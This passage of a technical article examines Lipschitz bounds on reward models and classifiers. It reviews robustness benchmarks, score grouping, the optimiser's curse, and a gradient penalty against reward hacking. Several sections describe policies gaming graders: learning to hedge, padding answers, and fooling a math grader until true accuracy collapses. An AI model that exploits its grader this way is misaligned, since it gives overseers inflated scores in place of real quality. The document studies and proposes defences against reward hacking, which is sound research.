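A network's Lipschitz bound could be lower only because its scores are smaller. Comparing networks that are equally accurate on unaltered inputs can help show whether constrained training makes them harder to fool. Newhouse and colleagues did this with two simple feed-forward classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both classified about 45% of the images correctly, but the one trained with Muon and spectral capping had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight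 decay.

These bounds use root-mean-square distances. Because an image has 3,072 coordinates and the output has ten, the Euclidean bounds are smaller by a factor of √(3,072/10) ≈ 17.5, at about 0.87 and 435.

Newhouse and colleagues attacked both networks on 2,000 test images with changes of increasing Euclidean length. As the changes grew, the constrained network kept more of its accuracy. Its average probability for the correct class started lower than the other network's but fell much more slowly. The accuracies are the better evidence, because the probabilities also depend on the scale of the scores.

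The constrained network is therefore more robust, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reason, because the two networks differ in their optimiser as well as in the weight constraint. The bounds differ by a factor of 500, but nobody measured how far each lies above the true constant, so the difference in actual sensitivity may be much smaller. An accuracy of 45% is also low for this data set. In a separate comparison where all the networks used Muon, spectral normalisation and capping lowered the bound and kept accuracy within one percentage point of that reached with weight decay.

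### Close answers and simple functions

A low Lipschitz constant hurts a reward model most on answers that have similar embeddings but differ in quality, because training can hardly reduce the loss on such pairs. With a constant of 1 and embeddings 0.1 apart, the Bradley–Terry loss stays above 0.64, only slightly below the 0.69 of a model that gives both answers the same score. Constraining the constant also hurt language modelling, where the transformer with a bound of 10 predicted text much less accurately than the unconstrained baseline.

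Limiting the norm of each layer costs more than limiting the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Huster, Chiang and Chadha raised this objection in *Limitations of the Lipschitz Constant as a Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their example is the absolute value |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

but the two layers have weights (1, −1) and (1, 1), each of length √2, so the product bound is 2.

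No other choice of weights gives a larger multiple of |x| with one hidden layer. Let the neurons have input weights aᵢ and output weights wᵢ, with both weight vectors of length at most 1. For large positive x, only neurons with positive aᵢ are on, and for large negative x, only those with negative aᵢ. The slope on the right minus the slope on the left is therefore the sum of wᵢ|aᵢ|, which is at most 1. For c|x| this difference is 2c, so c is at most 1/2.

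This is less serious for a grader, because |x|/2 ranks all inputs exactly as |x| does. But the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1/2 while its product bound is 1, so the certified distance for any score gap is half of what it could be. In deeper networks, such reductions can multiply.

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2019), Anil, Lucas and Grosse attributed the problem to the activation function. ReLU discards part of its input, and they proved that a ReLU network with spectral norms of at most 1 can have slope 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear. They proposed an activation that sorts its inputs in small groups, which keeps every value and never increases the distance between two inputs. A sorting network can compute |x| exactly with two layers of norm 1. The first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts the larger one first, and the output layer subtracts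 the second from the first and divides by √2. They also proved that sorting networks with suitable weight limits can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

The weight matrices must preserve distances too, or they reduce the network's steepness. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to produce such matrices. One is Björck orthogonalisation, which in its simplest form repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). This moves every singular value towards 1, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

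Sorting may not be essential in practice. Kuang and colleagues trained a ReLU classifier with a penalty on the product bound, and its bound was nearly exact.

### Noisy preferences and the size of the network

Better activations can't remove every lower limit on L. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke consider a network with p parameters that fits n training examples with d coordinates each. If the labels contain noise and the network fits them more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

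√(nd/p),

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The network has to bend sharply to pass through random errors at nearby points, and only a very large number of parameters lets it do so smoothly. With as many parameters as examples, the constant must be at least about √d. Keeping it near 1 takes about nd parameters.

The proof assumes inputs of length about 1 that are spread out like random points on a sphere, a squared-error loss, and weights that are not extremely large. Text embeddings and the Bradley–Terry loss don't meet these conditions exactly, so the formula is only a rough guide for reward models. For 51,200 examples with 4,096 coordinates, it gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of about 14 for a network with one million parameters on top of a frozen encoder. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the minimum is 0.16, which barely restricts the model.

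The theorem's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training data. Annotators often disagree, and a reward model that reproduces all their choices has also learned their mistakes. If a developer stops training earlier or penalises sharp changes in score, the model fits those choices less closely, and the theorem no longer rules out a low Lipschitz constant.

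## What a bound guarantees when a policy optimises the grader

When a reward model's Lipschitz bound is too large to be useful, one can still test the model's sensitivity by editing some text and comparing the scores. Such tests cover only the edits tried, whereas a proven bound covers every edit. Even a proven bound guarantees something about a trained policy's answers only with further assumptions about the answers' true quality and how far training has moved the policy.

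### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to the answer pairs in RewardBench. Some add quotation marks, spaces around punctuation or typos. Others paraphrase the text with a language model, or translate it into Spanish and back five times. Most of the edits affect both answers in the same way, so they should not change which answer ranks higher, even if they make the text uglier.

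Edits to the pairs in RewardBench often reduced accuracy in all ten of the leading reward models tested. In the benchmark's mathematics pairs, the correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one always follows the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case. Some edits pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, though a few of these were deliberately hostile, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

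Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They added ten times the squared difference between the two scores to a loss that fits the model's scores to existing ratings. The table gives accuracy on the original and the edited pairs.

| Category | Ordinary training, original | Ordinary training, edited | With penalty, original | With penalty, edited |
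|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat, hard pairs | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the loss of accuracy in the two chat categories. Smaller scores can't explain this, because accuracy depends only on the ranking. But the penalised model was less accurate on the original pairs in every category, and on safety it was less accurate on the edited pairs too. Most of the improvement came from edits that the model had never seen in training, and paraphrases contributed little. On the hard chat pairs, the accuracy lost to paraphrasing fell from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and on reasoning it rose from 4.9 to 5.5.

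In best-of-64 selection and in training on the selected answers, the penalised model led to better answers in up to 59% of comparisons with the ordinary model. The same language model wrote the paraphrases and judged the answers, so human comparisons would be stronger evidence.

### An audit of 26 reward models

An edit can weaken a preference without reversing it. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the Bradley–Terry probability that each reward model gave to the better answer before and after an edit. They divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops and tested whether chance could explain the drop. Five of their ten edits change the prompt, such as adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five change the answers, such as translating them or replacing words with synonyms.

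They write that 21 of the 26 models failed under both kinds of edit on chat data, but their results table seems to show fewer. In the table, fifteen models had a significant drop for at least one prompt edit and at least one answer edit, seven only for answer edits, and four for neither. Translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and synonyms did so for 20. The drops were much smaller on mathematics and code.

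Zang and colleagues also tested whether the audit predicts what happens in reinforcement learning. They chose five reward models with small drops and five with large ones, and used each to train one policy on clean text and one on edited text. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The larger a reward model's drops in the audit, the less often the policy trained on edited text won, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This correlation is strong, but it comes from ten models picked from the two ends of the range, which tends to inflate a correlation. The comparison also measures only how much edited text harms training, so a reward model could do well on it while producing two equally poor policies.

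### Different scores for equally good answers

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, consider answers that deserve the same score. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", a leading reward model called Skywork V1 gave these scores, among others:

| Answer | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 |
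| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 |

A reward model's scores for Strýcová and Hsieh differ by 6.5, even though they won the women's doubles together. Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity and argue that it causes reward hacking. Reward hacking can happen even when the model ranks every good answer above every bad one. Suppose bad answers score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. A policy that already writes good answers can still gain up to 1 point by learning whatever raises scores within the good group, such as a certain style.

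The remedy needs no retraining. It scores each answer four more times, each time switching off a random 2% of the network's units (Monte Carlo dropout), and uses the spread of these scores to measure uncertainty. It then groups answers whose scores probably lie within a chosen distance of each other and gives every answer in a group the same whole number as its reward.

To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on a mixture in which 80% of the pairs favoured following instructions and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". The policy trained on the raw scores hedged more and more and got worse at following instructions. The policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its performance. This is fairly direct evidence that a policy can learn a minor, irrelevant preference at the expense of the main one.

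The evidence from four existing reward models is weaker. Grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and Viswanathan and colleagues count the other 14 as unchanged. In one of those 14, average accuracy on the MATH test fell from 51.6% to 33.4%. This counts as unchanged only because one of the three training runs failed, which made the standard deviation very large. All the experiments used one base model and one training algorithm.

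Grouping scores does not lower the Lipschitz constant. It removes the differences within a group but adds a jump between neighbouring groups. On a continuous input space, a function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. Grouping can therefore make a reward harder to exploit but less smooth.

### What a measured change proves about L

Dividing score changes like these by the distance between the inputs also gives lower bounds on L. Changing "Novak Djokovic" to "Robert Farah" takes at most 14 character insertions, deletions or replacements, because the longer name has 14 characters including the space. The score falls by 18, so Skywork V1 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 18/14 ≈ 1.3 per character edit. An accuracy figure alone can't give this bound, because it includes neither the score change nor the distance.

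A steep change in score may also be correct. Replacing "Novak Djokovic" with "Jack Sock" also takes at most 14 edits and lowers the score by 17.5, a slope of at least 1.25, and the lower score is right. The undeserved change is about equally steep, so any limit on L strict enough to rule it out would also rule out this correct one.

### Extending a check to nearby answers

To say anything about errors, we need a true reward R\*, meaning the quality that the score is supposed to measure. Suppose someone has carefully checked one answer x₀ and found that its score is within e of its true reward. Let x be another answer to the same prompt at distance d from x₀. The error at x is then at most the sum of three parts:

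|r(x) − R\*(x)| ≤ |r(x) − r(x₀)| + |r(x₀) − R\*(x₀)| + |R\*(x₀) − R\*(x)|.

If the grader has Lipschitz bound L and the true reward has Lipschitz constant L\*, the first part is at most Ld and the last at most L\*d, hence

error at x ≤ e + (L + L\*)d.

If e = 0.1, L\* = 2.5 and d = 0.2 for the small grader from the earlier sections, its true constant of 2.5 limits the error to 1.1, while the product bound of 6.18 limits it only to about 1.84. Using the true constant instead of the product bound lowers the limit by 40%. Retraining the grader to reduce L could lower the limit further, but only to 0.6, because even when L = 0 the true reward may change while the score stays the same.

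The inequality also gives a condition for trusting a ranking. If two answers each lie within 0.2 of a checked one, the grader's error on each is at most 1.1, so if it scores one more than 2.2 above the other, that answer is better. With the product bound, the lead must exceed 3.67. The certificates in the earlier sections showed only that a ranking was stable, not that it was right.

The extra information comes from e and L\*, neither of which is in the weight matrices. People have to supply e by checking answers, and L\* is an assumption about the world. This assumption is strong for text, because L\* must be at least the drop in quality from inserting a "not" divided by the distance the insertion moves the input.

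Even for images, quality judgments can change over short distances. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained image classifiers to resist small changes, then searched for changes of Euclidean length up to 30 that would still fool the classifiers. The typical distance between two photographs in the data set is about 130. The changes they found also altered people's judgments, while random changes of length 30 had no effect on people. A commenter on the essay objects for a similar reason to the common practice of assuming that all points near a labelled example share its label. The commenter adds that asking people about each new point is slow, and that people may have blind spots too.

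### Covering the space of answers

The limit on the error is small only near checked answers. For the limit to hold everywhere with d = 0.2, every possible input must be within 0.2 of a checked answer. If the inputs fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, this takes at least 5ⁿ checked answers, because a ball of radius 0.2 has only 0.2ⁿ times the volume.

The table gives this number for three values of n. It also shows how much a million checked answers could achieve if placed as well as the volume allows, again with e = 0.1 and L = L\* = 2.5.

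| Coordinates | Checked answers needed for d = 0.2 | Smallest possible d with a million | Error limit with a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 25 | 0.001 | 0.105 |
| 30 | at least 9 × 10²⁰ | 0.63 | 3.25 |
| 4,096 | at least 10²⁸⁶³ | 0.997 | 5.08 |

With 4,096 coordinates, a single checked answer at the centre of the ball limits the error to 5.1 everywhere in the ball. Checking another 999,999 answers lowers this limit by less than 0.02. No realistic data set can lower it much, because the number of answers needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, n. Reducing L lowers the limit only in proportion.

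Real text fills only a small part of the space, so a developer might need far fewer checks by checking only near answers the policy writes. The developer then has to keep checking as the policy changes. Search can also lead away from ordinary text, to places nobody has checked.

### Limiting the average error of a policy

An average guarantee avoids the covering problem. Pair every answer from the initial policy with an answer from the trained policy to the same prompt, in such a way that each policy's answers keep their correct probabilities, and let D be the average distance within a pair. Training then raises the average score by at most LD. The error r − R\* is itself a function with Lipschitz constant at most L + L\*, so the average error rises by at most

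(L + L\*)D.

If L = L\* = 2.5 and D = 0.2, the policy's average score can rise by at most 0.5 and its average overrating by at most 1. A developer can find the starting error by checking a random sample of the initial policy's answers, which is feasible in any number of dimensions.

D is hard to keep small. Adding one token to the start of a 400-token answer can move its embeddings by about 20, which makes (L + L\*)D equal to 100. Reinforcement learning usually changes many more tokens than that.

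The usual penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't limit D either, because the divergence depends on the probabilities of answers and not on the distances between them. Suppose training raises the probability of one strange answer from one in a million to 1%. The divergence is then only about 0.08, however far that answer is from ordinary ones. If the distance is 1,000, the change adds about 10 to D, and the bound allows the average score to rise by about 25 when L is 2.5.

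### Errors that add up over an episode

Some graders score every step of a task, as in robot control, and developers usually discount each later reward by a factor γ slightly below 1. If the error at each step is at most E, the total error over an episode is at most

E(1 + γ + γ² + …) = E / (1 − γ).

With E = 1.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the error in the discounted total, E/(1 − γ), is 110. Positive and negative errors would partly cancel in an ordinary episode, but training a policy on the total favours episodes in which the errors are positive.

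If the states and actions of two episodes stay within distance d of each other at every step, the episodes' discounted total scores differ by at most Ld/(1 − γ), which is 50 for L = 2.5, d = 0.2 and γ = 0.99. The bound needs no assumption about the environment, because d is given.

A bound for a value function does need such an assumption. If each step can multiply the distance by c, the bound is finite for endless episodes only when γc is below 1, as in the earlier calculation for imitation learning. For c = 1.02 and the same values of L, d and γ, the limit on the difference in total score is 84 after 100 steps and about 880,000 after 1,000. In many tasks no modest c exists. For example, two computer commands may differ by one character, but one copies a file and the other deletes it.

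### Smooth graders that are wrong

A low Lipschitz constant doesn't make a grader accurate. The function −R\* has the same constant as R\* but ranks every pair of answers backwards. This appears in the error inequality as a large e, which can't be calculated from the weights.

Reward hacking can occur even where the score does not change steeply. Suppose a grader adds 0.01 for each token in an answer, whatever the token is. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.01 per token edit, so no single edit has a noticeable effect, but padding an answer with 1,000 tokens raises its score by 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 10 means that people prefer the padded answer more than 99.99% of the time. The Lipschitz bound permits the whole increase, because 1,000 edits at 0.01 each allow a change of exactly 10.

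To raise a score by m, the policy must move its answer by at least m/L. For the small grader, a gain of 10 requires a move of at least 4. If nothing limits how far the policy can move, the bound permits any score. It rules out large undeserved gains close to ordinary answers, but does not prevent gains that accumulate slowly over a long distance.

How much this matters depends on the grader's role. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a system is less likely to exploit a model whose output has little to do with its goal, such as a tool that inspects the system's inner workings, and the risk grows with the system's ability and computing power. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a function may classify nearly all natural inputs correctly and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones.

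### Agents that aim for a high grade

A policy trained on a reward model need not reason about that model. A different kind of system could propose plans, predict how a grader would rate each one, and carry out the plan with the highest predicted rating. There is an argument that nobody should build agents this way, even with a very good grader.

The argument is that such an agent succeeds by its own standard whenever it finds a plan that the grader overrates. If the task is to keep a garden healthy and some useless plan would be rated above any real gardening, the agent prefers the useless plan. A cleverer agent is better at finding such plans. A simple goal offers little protection, because any grader is likely to have large errors somewhere among an astronomical number of plans.

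An agent that chooses the highest-rated plan also tends to choose one the grader has overrated, even if it doesn't intend to exploit the grader's errors. This effect is known as the optimiser's curse. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The top-rated plan is then overrated by about 1.5 on average if the agent compares ten plans, by 3.2 if it compares a thousand, and by 4.9 if it compares a million. A Lipschitz bound limits how quickly errors grow around checked plans, but it doesn't stop the agent from comparing plans far from them.

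The proposed alternative is an agent that cares about the garden and uses ratings only as estimates. It would not want a plan that merely fools its own estimates, and would avoid search methods that tend to find such plans. The argument is therefore about the finished agent's goal, and doesn't apply to using a grader during training unless that training produces an agent whose goal is the grade.

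One reply is that planning may be too effective to give up. If people will build systems that search for highly rated plans anyway, someone has to find out how to make the search safe. An agent that searches less thoroughly may also lose to a competitor that searches without restriction. Defenders of the argument answer that unrestricted search is wasteful, because the agent must spend effort protecting its ratings from plans it generated itself.

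A second, harder objection is that an agent with good aims still has to look for plans, and it can fool itself even within the limited set it considers. People fall for scams and adopt strange ideologies, though nobody designed them to maximise a rating. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might meet such ideas just as often. The defenders accept that some risk remains but expect it to be much smaller, because such an agent has a reason to avoid misleading ideas rather than seek them out. Nobody has tested this on systems capable enough to settle the question.

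Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the initial policy falls between the two designs. In its ideal form, it multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the score and λ is the weight of the penalty. An overrated answer that the initial policy would write once in a million attempts needs about 14λ of extra score to gain a factor of a million. The penalty therefore protects against rare errors of moderate size, but not against sufficiently large ones.

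People have long disputed whether graders can become robust enough for strong optimisation. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, and Paul Christiano, lead author of an early paper on learning from human preferences. Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by gradient descent, even with much more computing power, would keep strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano thought that larger networks, more data and training on adversarial examples would probably be enough to resist small changes to natural images. The essay treats the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues as some evidence for Christiano's view. But that experiment concerns changes of limited size to ordinary photographs, and a policy's search has no such limit.

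### Steering the policy towards flat regions

Developers can also leave the grader as it is and change how the policy trains. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise

average score − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average score, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's own parameters, and γ here sets the strength of the penalty. The name resembles the gradient penalty for graders, but that method differentiates the score with respect to the grader's input and changes the grader. Here the grader and its Lipschitz constant stay the same, and the policy moves towards solutions where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the score. (SignCert-PO also acts on the policy's training, but its radius concerns changes to the weights of the reward head.)

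Their theory uses a Lipschitz condition on the true reward to detect errors. Suppose two answers are at most δ apart and their scores differ by more than K. If L\*δ is smaller than K, the true rewards can't differ that much, so the grader must be wrong about the size of the gap. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the grader's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's answers then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

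2(σ(K) − σ(L\*δ))² · P,

where P is the probability that two answers from the policy form such a pair. With K = 2, L\* = 2.5, δ = 0.2 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013. A second part of the theory shows that a sufficiently flat region of the policy's parameters puts an upper limit on P, but it assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which language models don't have.

The experiments use language models, and the gradient penalty outperformed the usual divergence penalty. On AlpacaFarm, a policy with 3 billion parameters trained with the gradient penalty won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, compared with 52.8% for the divergence penalty and 44.2% for neither. The difference was larger when a small language model graded answers to school mathematics problems. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters reached a true accuracy of 67.8% with the gradient penalty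 and 55.5% with the divergence penalty. With neither, it learned to fool the grader, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could draw a policy towards a region where the score is flat and wrong, though they didn't observe this in their experiments. A smooth grader would make such regions harder to notice, because neither the policy's gradient nor a sudden change in score would reveal them.
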